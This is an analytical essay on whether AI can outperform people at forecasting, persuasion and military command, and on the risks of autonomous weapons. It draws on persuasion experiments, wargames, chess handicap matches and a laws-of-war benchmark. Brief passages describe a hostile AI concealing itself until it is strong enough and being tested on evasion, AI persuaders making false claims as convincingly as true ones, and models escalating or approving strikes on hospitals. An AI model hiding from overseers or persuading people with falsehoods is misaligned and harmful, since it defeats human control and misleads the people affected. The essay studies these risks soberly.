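In October 2025, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty, and the best model scored 0.101. These scores are roughly what forecasters would get by always giving the correct answer a probability of 72 and 68 per cent respectively. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

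Many of ForecastBench's questions ask about share prices, temperatures and the like, so even a clear AI win there would not establish that AI is better at forecasting geopolitics. AI can now beat strong individual forecasters, which many people would not have expected from the prediction. But neither the Cup win nor the 2025 comparison shows that AI meaningfully outperforms a trained team with tools, so the forecasting half of the prediction still holds as worded.

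### Persuasion against experts

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group talked to an AI system about something non-political.

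The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The AI systems still changed people's views more than any of the human groups did.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None required | 8.2 |
| 87 selected people | Among the best in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 5.6 |
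| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | About eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

AI's main advantage was how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

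Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling when their partner was making things up. A government could therefore use such a system to spread false claims in another country. Making false claims would be riskier in talks between governments, because officials can check them and remember who misled them.

Most of the effect had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation may be enough to influence a decision someone makes the same day, but a lasting change in opinion would probably require repeated contact.

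The fourth experiment measured action through donations to Save the Children. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had previously raised money for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

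### What persuasion shows about diplomacy

These experiments are closer to a public information campaign than to diplomacy. The participants did not know their partners and had little at stake. Diplomats negotiate, often over many years, with professionals who have instructions from their own governments and want something in return. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that the results might differ in face-to-face conversation. Cicero, Meta's AI for the board game Diplomacy, had to negotiate with opponents who wanted to win, but it played only at roughly human level.

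Speed would also help less in most negotiations, because a foreign ministry can take a week to answer a proposal and have a whole team write the reply. AI might be more useful behind the scenes, for example by suggesting trades that both sides would accept, but these experiments did not test that.

### Does the evidence refute the prediction?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, calls the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For persuasion in general, AI has clearly outperformed trained people in text conversations, which weakens the argument that people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

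But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's view of a policy is not such an act. Donating part of a £1 bonus costs the donor money, but many people want to help children and may be glad they gave. The experiment therefore comes close to what the prediction describes but doesn't quite match it.

The experiments also excluded much of the help that the prediction allowed for. The debaters worked alone, and Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. This also prevented the debaters from using prepared answers, which could have offset some of AI's speed advantage. A fairer test of the prediction would let a team of debaters search and paste from a shared library of arguments they had written themselves. The part of the prediction about self-interest is harder to test, because researchers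 can't ethically persuade people to do themselves serious harm. They could instead use a game in which participants would lose a small sum of money by following the persuader's advice.

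## Is war too different from games for AI to outperform people at it?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns two skills, forecasting and persuasion. Several writers on strategy go further and argue that war as a whole is too unlike a game for AI to match people at commanding it. Even if they are wrong, a more skilful AI commander could still lose to a larger force.

### Prediction and judgment

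In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide every decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the available data, and "judgment" to mean deciding how good or bad each possible result would be. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and they argue that this makes human judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

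Suppose software estimates the probability p that a building is an enemy headquarters. Destroying a headquarters has a value V, and destroying a civilian building by mistake has a cost C. Leaving aside the law of war, which imposes further limits, a strike is worthwhile only if:

p > C / (C + V)

If a commander considers a mistake four times as bad as a success is good, the software's estimated probability of success must be above 80 per cent to justify acting. If a mistake is 19 times as bad, the estimate must be above 95 per cent. Better software makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't determine which ratio is right.

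Goldfarb and Lindsay use the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment to sort military work into four groups.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Logistics and administration: machines have the advantage | Targeting: automation risks serious errors |
| Difficult judgment | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people have the advantage |

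The argument still leaves room for AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when people can specify their judgment in advance, a machine can apply it to many cases. For example, a commander who sets the threshold at 95 per cent could have software apply it to thousands of buildings. The need for human judgment about aims also doesn't show that AI would be worse at choosing the means, since a government might pursue a foolish aim with an army that wins most of its battles.

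The line between prediction and judgment has also become less clear since 2020, when Goldfarb and Lindsay described nearly every impressive AI achievement as a triumph of prediction. A language model can now discuss how to weigh a military gain against civilian deaths and recommend a threshold. It is less clear that anyone should rely on its recommendation, because GPT-5.2 became far more willing to escalate when Payne's simulated crises had a deadline.

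The argument about data is harder to answer, because an enemy can interfere with the data. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that armed forces may lack the good data and clear judgment that help AI succeed in business. A well-known story, which *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells but calls apocryphal, makes a similar point. A computer loaded with data about the Vietnam War was asked when the United States would win, and answered that the war had been won in 1965.

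An enemy can also change the problem. If software becomes good at finding headquarters, the enemy might move one into a hospital. The software may still identify it correctly, but a strike would now do much more harm, so deciding whether to attack is harder. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars fought with AI to be longer and less decisive, contrary to the common view that AI will speed them up.

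### Finding new explanations

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general* that more data or computing power could never make AI a good commander. In their view, command depends on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to an explanation for it, and this is too different from the induction that machine learning depends on, which is generalising from past cases.

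*Creative leaps in theory* illustrates the difference between abduction and induction with a visit to a shop. A customer who sees someone in a particular outfit and concludes that the person works there is using abduction. This conclusion may be wrong, because the person could have chosen those clothes for another reason. A customer who notices that four of the ten people present are dressed identically, and generalises that people dressed that way are employees, is using induction.

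Commanders face this kind of problem constantly. If an enemy brigade stops using its radios, it may have withdrawn, its equipment may have failed, or it may be preparing to attack in silence. A machine can choose among explanations like these. *Interactive computations* describes inferring a chess opponent's strategy from their previous moves as a form of abduction, and Ataraxos does something similar when it estimates the identity of hidden Stratego pieces.

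It is harder to think of an explanation that isn't on the list. Bayes' rule can shift probability between known explanations, but it cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. If a staff gives withdrawal a 70 per cent chance, equipment failure 30 per cent and a silent attack none, it will never discover the attack by updating these numbers. Someone has to add the missing possibility, and Hunter and Bowen's argument is strongest on this point.

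However, the way a system learned does not settle what it can do afterwards. Hunter and Bowen were arguing about "narrow" AI, and cited the view that general AI exists only in science fiction. General-purpose models have since formed and tested theories about unfamiliar network defences in AISI's tests, and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. These models may have been recombining ideas from their training, but human officers also draw on what they have studied and experienced.

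Human commanders often fail at this task too. In May 1940, French and British generals poured forces into the Low Countries while the main German attack came through the hilly Ardennes forest further south. The correct explanation of the German movements was available to them, but they did not reach it in time. An AI commander would need to do better than real generals, who are not perfect reasoners.

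Hunter and Bowen also point to undecidability, which they call the biggest of the hurdles they identify. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof in their notes that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to contain such problems. But people still play Magic, and some play much better than others. A proof that no program can solve every position does not show that no program can beat the best human player, who cannot solve every position either.

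A test would be more informative than further argument about logic. The umpires of a wargame could secretly give the enemy a weapon or tactic that appears in no published source. Teams of officers and AI systems would receive the same incomplete reports and write down their explanations every hour. The umpires could then measure how soon each team found the real cause and how many false alarms it raised. Without an agreed test, a sceptic could describe any success by AI as induction, so no result could count against the argument.

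### Friction and chance

Carl von Clausewitz, a 19th-century Prussian general, used the word friction for the countless small problems that make even simple things difficult in war, such as a lost message, a muddy road or an exhausted driver's wrong turn. His contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss officer, thought war was more open to calculation. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* reports that US military doctrine leans towards Jomini and German doctrine towards Clausewitz, so armed forces disagreed long before AI about how far war can be calculated.

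AI can reduce some kinds of friction. Software doesn't get tired, and it can revise a timetable within seconds of a report that a bridge is down. But AI also adds friction. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe military staff struggling to connect systems, negotiate access to data and fix configuration problems, which takes up time the technology should have saved.

Weisiger argues that an extremely intelligent AI might identify the best available gamble in a war, but chance could still make it fail. Germany's plan in 1940 succeeded, for example, but if the French and British had understood it sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers.

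Weisiger adds that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, like careful players of matching pennies. Even a perfect player wins only half the time against someone who chooses heads or tails at random. He concludes that a perfect intelligence would still lose a significant share of its contests.

People rarely play that well in more complicated games. Stratego also rewards unpredictability, yet Ataraxos easily beat its best human opponent. Chance also matters less when there are many decisions. Suppose an AI commander has a 60 per cent chance of winning each battle, and the side that wins most of the battles wins the war. If the battles are independent, its chance of winning the war rises to 68 per cent with five battles and about 85 per cent with 25.

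The calculation also shows that chance matters most when there are few contests. A poker program can play thousands of hands, so luck evens out and skill decides the result. A country may fight only one or two decisive campaigns in a generation, and losing the first can prevent it from fighting the second. A modest advantage in skill is therefore more dependable in a long series of small engagements than in a single bold attack.

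### Learning from rare and changing wars

Large wars are rare, and each one changes the next. In *Could GPT-5 revolutionize military strategy?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI has done well at games that have stable rules and are easy to simulate. Wars change with technology, politics, geography and many other conditions, and nobody can simulate them perfectly.

Marcus also argued that general-purpose models could not play even stable games well. He compared GPT-4 to the best programs of 1976 at chess and to a small child at rock-paper-scissors. This part of his argument is out of date, since newer models can learn unfamiliar games without instructions. His point about simulation still holds, as the unexpected crashes of AI racing drones showed.

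Wars also change as they are fought. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both armies responded to drones with targeted jamming and simple nets. If a fifth of what a system had learned about the enemy went out of date each month, only about 26 per cent of it would still be correct after six months without retraining. With monthly retraining, at least 80 per cent would stay correct. In such a war, an army that collects data and updates its software quickly could beat one that started with better software.

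Human officers have the same shortage of experience. Few generals have commanded in more than one major war, so most of what they know comes from history, exercises and colleagues. Language models have access to much of the same written history. The shortage is much less severe at the tactical level, where an army may fly thousands of drones in a week and record what happened to each one. The rarity of war is therefore a good reason to doubt AI's skill at grand strategy, but a weaker reason to doubt its skill in engagements that happen every day.

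### The case for a general strategic ability

Other writers regard strategy as a general ability to plan towards a distant goal against intelligent opponents, which a sufficiently intelligent system could apply anywhere, including in war. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included it among six "superpowers" that a highly intelligent machine might have, along with hacking, social manipulation and others.

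The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* defines "strategically superhuman" agents as AI agents that are better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. It argues that AI could reach this level before it surpasses people at everything. These agents would need to predict how people and groups behave, persuade them, build coalitions, and plan and gather resources over years. They would not need every human skill, because an agent that was bad at solving a Rubik's Cube by hand, for example, could pay or persuade a person to do it.

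AI may not need to master every part of war to outperform people at it. A general does not need to drive a tank or repair a radio, and an AI commander could likewise leave the tasks it does badly to soldiers, provided they followed its orders.

AI has done well in tests of persuasion and forecasting, but no published test shows an AI system building a coalition over several years or holding one together when its members' interests diverge. Building and maintaining coalitions is central to winning a war, and it is the part of the definition furthest from existing benchmarks.

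One reader of the essay objected that an agent on a laptop, without money or influence, would pose little threat however well it reasoned. The essay's author replied that such an agent would not count as strategically superhuman, because the definition includes the means to act. This makes the definition consistent, but it combines skill with resources, so we cannot use it to work out how much of one can replace the other.

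Another reader objected that people will have AI tools too, so the best human groups will keep improving. The author agreed that this could keep people ahead but doubted that it would, because AI agents could adopt most of the same tools.

People may also refuse to follow a good plan. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that advanced AI will produce "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". If commanders reject every plan they cannot understand, they lose much of the benefit of a superior planner. If they accept such plans, they may not be able to tell a brilliant one from a mistake, as happened for a while in an Army War College wargame.

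### How much skill can make up for numbers

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed a simple model of the trade-off between quality and numbers during the First World War. Two forces of size A and B shoot at each other. Each unit in force A destroys enemy units at a rate a, and each unit in force B does so at a rate b:

dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

Each side therefore loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a × A² − b × B² stays the same throughout the battle. The two forces destroy each other completely when:

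a × A² = b × B²

This is Lanchester's square law. If B is twice as large as A, then B² is four times as large as A², so each unit in the smaller force must be four times as effective to draw. The table shows what happens when 100 units fight 200.

| Effectiveness of each unit in the smaller force, compared with the larger | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal | The larger force wins with 173 units left |
| Twice as effective | The larger force wins with 141 left |
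| Three times | The larger force wins with 100 left |
| Four times | Both forces destroy each other |
| Five times | The smaller force wins with 45 left |

Numbers matter so much in the model because a larger force has more shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. An army that used AI to double the effectiveness of every unit would still lose badly to one twice its size.

AI might reach a factor of four at some tasks. The best-known estimate from Ukraine implies that automatic guidance made drones about five times as likely to hit their targets. But that estimate is uncertain, and a force whose drones hit more often may still run out of targets or operators. Nobody has published a comparable figure for better planning. DASH-3 measured how many plans were workable, but not how much they would help the forces carrying them out.

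The square law also does not fit every kind of fighting. If soldiers can only fight one opponent at a time, as in a narrow passage, the larger side's extra soldiers have to wait their turn. A force outnumbered two to one then needs only twice the effectiveness to draw. The result is similar when artillery crews fire into an area without seeing their targets.

### Playing chess without a queen

Chess can be used to test the same question, because a stronger player can start with fewer pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100, describes playing the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's rating was about 3,549, which would give titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game.

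The chess engine Stockfish lost about 90 per cent of its games against titotal when it played without its queen. It won about half when it played without two bishops, although they played only a few of those games. It won nearly all of its games when it played without one rook, and titotal needed about 50 games to beat it once.

The amateur's method was to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, a full set of pieces and pawns is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, so the full side leads by 30 per cent. After both sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the totals are 27 and 18, and the lead grows to 50 per cent. Equal losses help the larger side, as they do in Lanchester's model.

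titotal concluded that every level of intelligence has some shortage of resources it cannot overcome. That is probably true, but the experiment underestimated how large the shortage has to be. Stockfish chooses moves that would work against a nearly perfect opponent. When it starts without a queen, almost every move loses to such an opponent, so it has little reason to prefer moves that would confuse an amateur.

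Developers of Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, have since trained versions specifically to play with missing pieces. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), even the best programs could not consistently beat strong players with this handicap before 2023. The new versions do much better because their training and settings suit an opponent who makes human mistakes.

| Leela's handicap | Human opponents | Speed | Result |
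|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 17 players, from strong amateurs to an international master | Slow | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | Fast | Leela won by 9.5 to 4.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Fast | Leela won by 14 to 2 |
| A queen, with the opponent giving up a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Fast | Xiong won by 20 to 14 |

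Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the first result, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports the Nakamura matches. Kaufman runs these versions of Leela on his home computers. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), he reports that Xiong was the only player to win a $300 prize for beating the program over a series of games, and that several other grandmasters tried and failed.

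An amateur could usually beat Stockfish when it played without a queen. But the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player needs to be close to international master level to break even in fast games against its program when it has no queen. The speed of the games may explain part of this difference, but the main change was that Leela had learned to play from a losing position against people. Estimates of how far skill can make up for missing pieces therefore depend on whether the system has been trained to play at a disadvantage.

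Leela also did much better when its human opponents had less time to think. Playing without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games but only 2,321 in slow ones. If the same pattern held in war, AI's skill would make up for a much larger shortage of forces in a fast engagement than in a siege or a long negotiation.

Extra resources also help less when people don't know how to use them. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake. Similarly, a poorly trained army may gain little from twice as many tanks.

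### Changing the contest

Lanchester's model and chess both fix the conditions of the fight in advance. In Lanchester's model, all forces are present and shooting from the start, and in chess, both players can see the whole board. Commanders spend much of their effort trying to avoid fighting under such conditions, and better decisions could have their largest effect on those efforts.

If the smaller force of 100 can catch the larger one split into two groups of 100, and fight one group after the other, the enemy's total strength under the square law falls from 200², or 40,000, to 100² + 100², or 20,000. The smaller force now needs units only twice as effective as the enemy's to draw. If it can fight the enemy as four separate groups of 50, one at a time, the total falls to 10,000, and it can draw with units no better than the enemy's.

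A commander who achieved this would make up for being outnumbered without better weapons. The commander could get the same result by deceiving the enemy into sending part of its force to the wrong place, as the Germans did in 1940. But a competent opponent tries to keep its forces close enough to support one another, and drones and satellites make it harder to surprise one group before others can help.

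Defenders have other ways to limit a more intelligent attacker. Weisiger describes how modern armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AI might find the route through such a defence that minimises losses, but he expects heavy losses even then. Equipment also wears out or gets destroyed quickly, so an attacker could be limited more by how fast it can resupply than by the quality of its plans.

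The choice of when to fight also matters. titotal imagined people discovering a hostile AI early and bringing overwhelming force against it. A reader objected that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would not reveal itself while it was weak. Whether it could stay hidden is uncertain, since evasion was the skill in which GPT-6 Astra barely improved in Irregular's tests. Even so, the chess comparison leaves out the choice of timing, because a chess player cannot delay the game until the missing queen has been replaced.

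A series of victories may not achieve the aim of a war. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred form of government. He also argues that no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear power by force, because a single surviving weapon could do intolerable damage. Better battlefield decisions would do little to remove either limit.

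### When both sides have AI

These examples give AI to only one side. If both armies adopt equally good systems, the advantage largely cancels out. In Lanchester's model, if every unit on both sides becomes four times as effective, the force of 200 still beats the force of 100 with 173 units left, but the battle takes a quarter of the time.

The model gives a rough idea of how much a temporary lead would help. Suppose AI doubled a force's effectiveness every year, much faster than anyone has shown. An army six months ahead of its rival would be about 1.4 times as effective per unit. Under the square law, it could draw against an enemy about 19 per cent larger. To draw against an enemy twice its size, it would need a two-year lead.

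The spread of cyber skills to openly available models suggests that a rival may be able to obtain a similar model within months. Armies may take much longer to put a new model to use, so a country's lead could depend more on its training, data and procurement than on having the best model. Weisiger expects the widest gap between armies that have learned to use AI and those that have not prepared for modern war at all, and a smaller one between two advanced armies.

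## How does growing AI capability change the concerns about autonomous weapons?

Lanchester's model covers only the units each army loses, but most objections to autonomous weapons concern other harms, such as civilian deaths, accidental wars and killings for which nobody is held responsible. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous, because an operator chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

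Some of these concerns depend heavily on how well AI skill generalises. If it generalises well, a weapon would work about as reliably in war as in tests. If it generalises poorly, the weapon would fail almost everywhere outside its training conditions. If it generalises unevenly, the weapon would work in most conditions but fail in a few that its makers did not foresee.

| Concern | Skill generalises well | Skill generalises poorly | Skill generalises unevenly |
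|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for combatants | Fewer errors per attack | Many errors, which tests should reveal | Few errors in tests, many in some places |
| Escalation at machine speed | Fewer false alarms, but less time to catch them | Frequent false alarms | Failures in crises that nobody could rehearse |
| Cheap weapons in many hands | Small groups gain a lot of power | Small groups gain little | Small groups pick the tasks that work |
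| Pressure to remove people | Strong | Weak | Strong, even where people are still needed |
| Weapons that are hacked or exceed orders | Each failure can do more damage | Each failure does less damage | Good behaviour in tests may not last in war |
| Gaps in accountability | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Moral objection to machines that kill | Remains | Remains | Remains |

### Mistaking civilians for combatants

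Suppose that recognition software correctly identifies 99 per cent of combatants and 99 per cent of civilians. The share of its alarms that are wrong depends on the proportion of combatants to civilians among the people it scans. The table shows the results for 10,000 people in two different places.

| | 1 person in 100 is a combatant | 50 people in 100 are combatants |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 100 | 5,000 |
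| Civilians | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 4,950 |
| False alarms | 99 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are wrong | 50% | 1% |

The software and its error rate are the same in both columns. In the town behind the lines, there are so many civilians that false alarms from just 1 per cent of them equal the alarms from all the combatants. An army that tested the software on the front line and found 1 per cent of its alarms wrong would therefore learn almost nothing about how it would perform in the town.

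Better software helps less than one might expect. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about 9 per cent of alarms at the first location would still be wrong. To reduce that share to 1 per cent, the software would have to correctly identify about 99.99 per cent of civilians.

The example also optimistically assumes that the software stays equally accurate in a new setting. Fighters in a town may wear ordinary clothes, and civilians may carry tools that look like weapons. If accuracy fell to 95 per cent there, about 84 per cent of the alarms would be wrong.

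Recognising targets is only part of what international humanitarian law requires. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Software can correctly identify a combatant without establishing whether he is trying to surrender or how many children are in the next room.

### Could better weapons protect civilians?

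The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on military AI, claims that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". There is a serious case for this, because soldiers also shoot the wrong people. Ramos (2026) concedes this in the title of *We Shot the Wrong People*, which argues for human judgment and opens with a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and they may fire early because waiting could kill them. Software doesn't tire, and a drone can wait for a better look because no crew dies if the enemy shoots it down. If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

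One reply is that armies may attack more often. If an army attacks 1,000 times and one in ten attacks kills a civilian, 100 civilians die. If new weapons halve that rate but make attacks so cheap that the army carries out 3,000, 150 civilians die. This is a realistic worry, because a US doctrine document on targeting predicts that AI will "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

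Software also repeats its mistakes. Other soldiers usually don't repeat a frightened soldier's error, but if a program mistakes farmers carrying irrigation pipes for men with rocket launchers, every drone running it will do the same until somebody notices. A force of soldiers and a force of drones could therefore have the same average error rate but very different risks of a massacre.

Autonomous weapons may also need to be compared with soldiers who use the same software, rather than with unaided soldiers. An army with excellent recognition software could use it to veto attacks instead of starting them, so that a weapon fires only when both the soldier and the software identify a combatant. If each independently mistook 1 civilian in 100 for a combatant, both would misidentify about 1 civilian in 10,000. In practice their errors would overlap, since fog and poor light cause both to make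 mistakes, but the combination could still protect civilians better than either alone. It would also miss more real combatants, and a person may not have time to decide when a missile is seconds away. The humanitarian argument for better software is strong, but it supports removing soldiers only where they add more errors than they catch.

### Language models and the laws of war

The most detailed public test of AI on the laws of war, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026), evaluates language models that give tactical advice. It uses 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Many pose a legal dilemma, such as an enemy position beside a hospital or fighters who use civilians as shields. Nine models wrote a course of action for each scenario. Three military lawyers turned the law into checklists, which three language models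 used to grade the answers. The compliance score is the share of legal tests that a model's recommendation passed.

| Type of model | Recommendations that complied with the law | Relevant legal limits that the model mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85.0–92.0% | 82.5–90.4% |
| Three large models that anyone can download | 75.6–82.2% | 70.1–78.3% |
| Three small models run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% | 25.4–30.2% |
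| The same small models, compressed | 7.5–14.5% | Not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and Llama-3.2-3B the lowest. The models that mentioned more of the legal limits broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a limit. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. The leading models mostly erred in difficult cases about whether force was proportionate, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are legally protected.

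A reminder helped, as would be expected if the cause is a failure to notice. Five of the models could reason before answering, which raised their compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest telling models to list three legal limits before recommending anything, which would be easy to do.

Compression is a bigger problem for weapons. A drone has little room for computers and may lose its radio link, so any language model on board would have to be small. Engineers can compress a model further by storing each of its numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B this way cut its tactical quality score from 0.17 to 0.10 and its legal compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. The other two small models also lost proportionally more compliance than tactical quality. An army that tested the full version of a model and then fielded a compressed one would be relying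 on a compliance score that no longer applied.

The leading models also performed unevenly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 for tactical quality in open country and 0.80 in cities. The model's overall score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with contradictory reports, which a real enemy would try to supply. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction.

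The ranking of the leading models is unreliable. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were judges as well as test subjects. In a check on 27 cases, the best single judges agreed with human experts 25 times, an error rate of about 7 per cent, which is close to Claude's violation rate of 8 per cent. Errors of that size cannot explain the gap between 92 and 31 per cent, however. No officers took the test, so nobody knows whether a trained human would score above or below 92 per cent under the same conditions. Developers have since released stronger models, so the leading scores could now be considerably higher.

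### Why uneven skill may be the worst case

A weapon that performs badly everywhere should fail an army's tests, but one that performs well in only some settings can pass them. Suppose an army tests three systems in open country, accepts any with an error rate below 2 per cent, and then makes 10,000 attacks, 3,000 of them in towns.

| System | Error rate in open country | Error rate in towns | Accepted? | Mistaken attacks |
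|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 20% | No | 0 |
| Good | 1% | 1% | Yes | 100 |
| Uneven | 1% | 20% | Yes | 670 |

A system that performs well at some tasks and badly at others does the most harm, because an army that sees it succeed in testing is more likely to use it where it fails. Early results from AI-guided drones in Ukraine could mislead buyers about how well the drones would choose targets themselves, since the high hit rates come mostly from attacks in which a person had chosen the target.

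The result depends on the army rejecting the poor system. A country that is losing a war might field it anyway, and the system would then make 2,000 mistaken attacks. Whether uneven skill is worse than poor skill therefore depends partly on how strictly institutions test systems and whether they act on what they find.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring in the field is the main way to discover that a system that did well in tests is failing elsewhere.

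An army can also limit a weapon to the conditions in which it has passed its tests. That would remove most of the extra harm in the example, provided that commanders respected the limit and could tell when they had crossed it. They would find it harder to notice a change in how the enemy dresses than to see the edge of a town on a map.

### Escalation at machine speed

When two automated forces meet, each may react to the other before any person understands what has happened. A false alarm could then start a fight that neither government wanted. More accurate systems raise fewer false alarms, but armed forces may use this to justify removing the people who used to catch those errors.

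Suppose that the automated defences of two rival navies meet 20 times a day, and that each meeting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. That makes one false alarm every 50 days on average. If an officer has time to check and catches nine out of ten, one gets through every 500 days. Now suppose that a new system is ten times as accurate, and that its accuracy persuades the navies to remove the officer. They can respond faster, but one false alarm still gets through every 500 days. If they had kept the officer, one would get through every 5,000 days.

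When autonomous systems are poor, the danger is obvious, so both sides have a reason to keep officers involved. Systems with uneven skills are harder to manage because the worst failures may occur when two rival systems interact for the first time. Each navy can test its own software against copies of itself, but not against its rival's secret software. In Payne's simulated crises, even leading language models misread each other at decisive moments.

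The time available for a decision also depends on which systems governments build. A ship under missile attack has to respond within seconds, and navies have used automatic guns to do this for decades. A decision to strike another country's missile base can usually wait while officials consult each other. Much of the risk of fast escalation comes from automating decisions that do not need to be fast.

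### Pressure to remove people

The Pentagon revised the US targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to NDTV, the doctrine describes a move from systems in which people start every action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News, whose report NDTV carries, that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not choose or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine concerns future systems and the official was describing current ones.

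Better drones find more targets, which puts more pressure on the officers who check them. Suppose ten drones each propose one target a minute, and an officer needs 30 seconds to check a proposal. The officer can check only two of the ten targets proposed each minute. The army can let the other eight wait, assign four more officers, or let the officer approve targets without checking them.

Improvements in AI also make the officer who reviews its proposals seem less useful. If one proposal in five is wrong, having an officer reject the bad ones is plainly worth the delay. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the officer may approve hundreds in a row without finding a mistake and become less attentive. Staff officers at the US Army War College have already given a flawed AI plan too much credit. An army might reasonably conclude that a bored officer adds nothing, and it could be right if the software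 were that reliable everywhere.

Because AI skill is uneven, removing the officer who checks a weapon's decisions is a mistake that is hard to notice. The army saves time every day, but the harm appears only when conditions change. By then the army may have cut the posts and lost the people who knew how to do the work. Competition adds to the problem because a commander who keeps the check is slower than an enemy who doesn't.

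### Cheap weapons in many hands

The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, A News reports. A small university team can now train a champion Stratego player for under $8,000, and models that anyone can download follow the leading ones within months. Only a few states could use such AI skill if it required huge teams and secret data.

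The limits of current small models offer some reassurance. In tests by Li and colleagues, the small models ran on a gaming laptop, which any armed group could afford, but gave very poor tactical advice. Those models date from early 2026, and later ones may give better advice.

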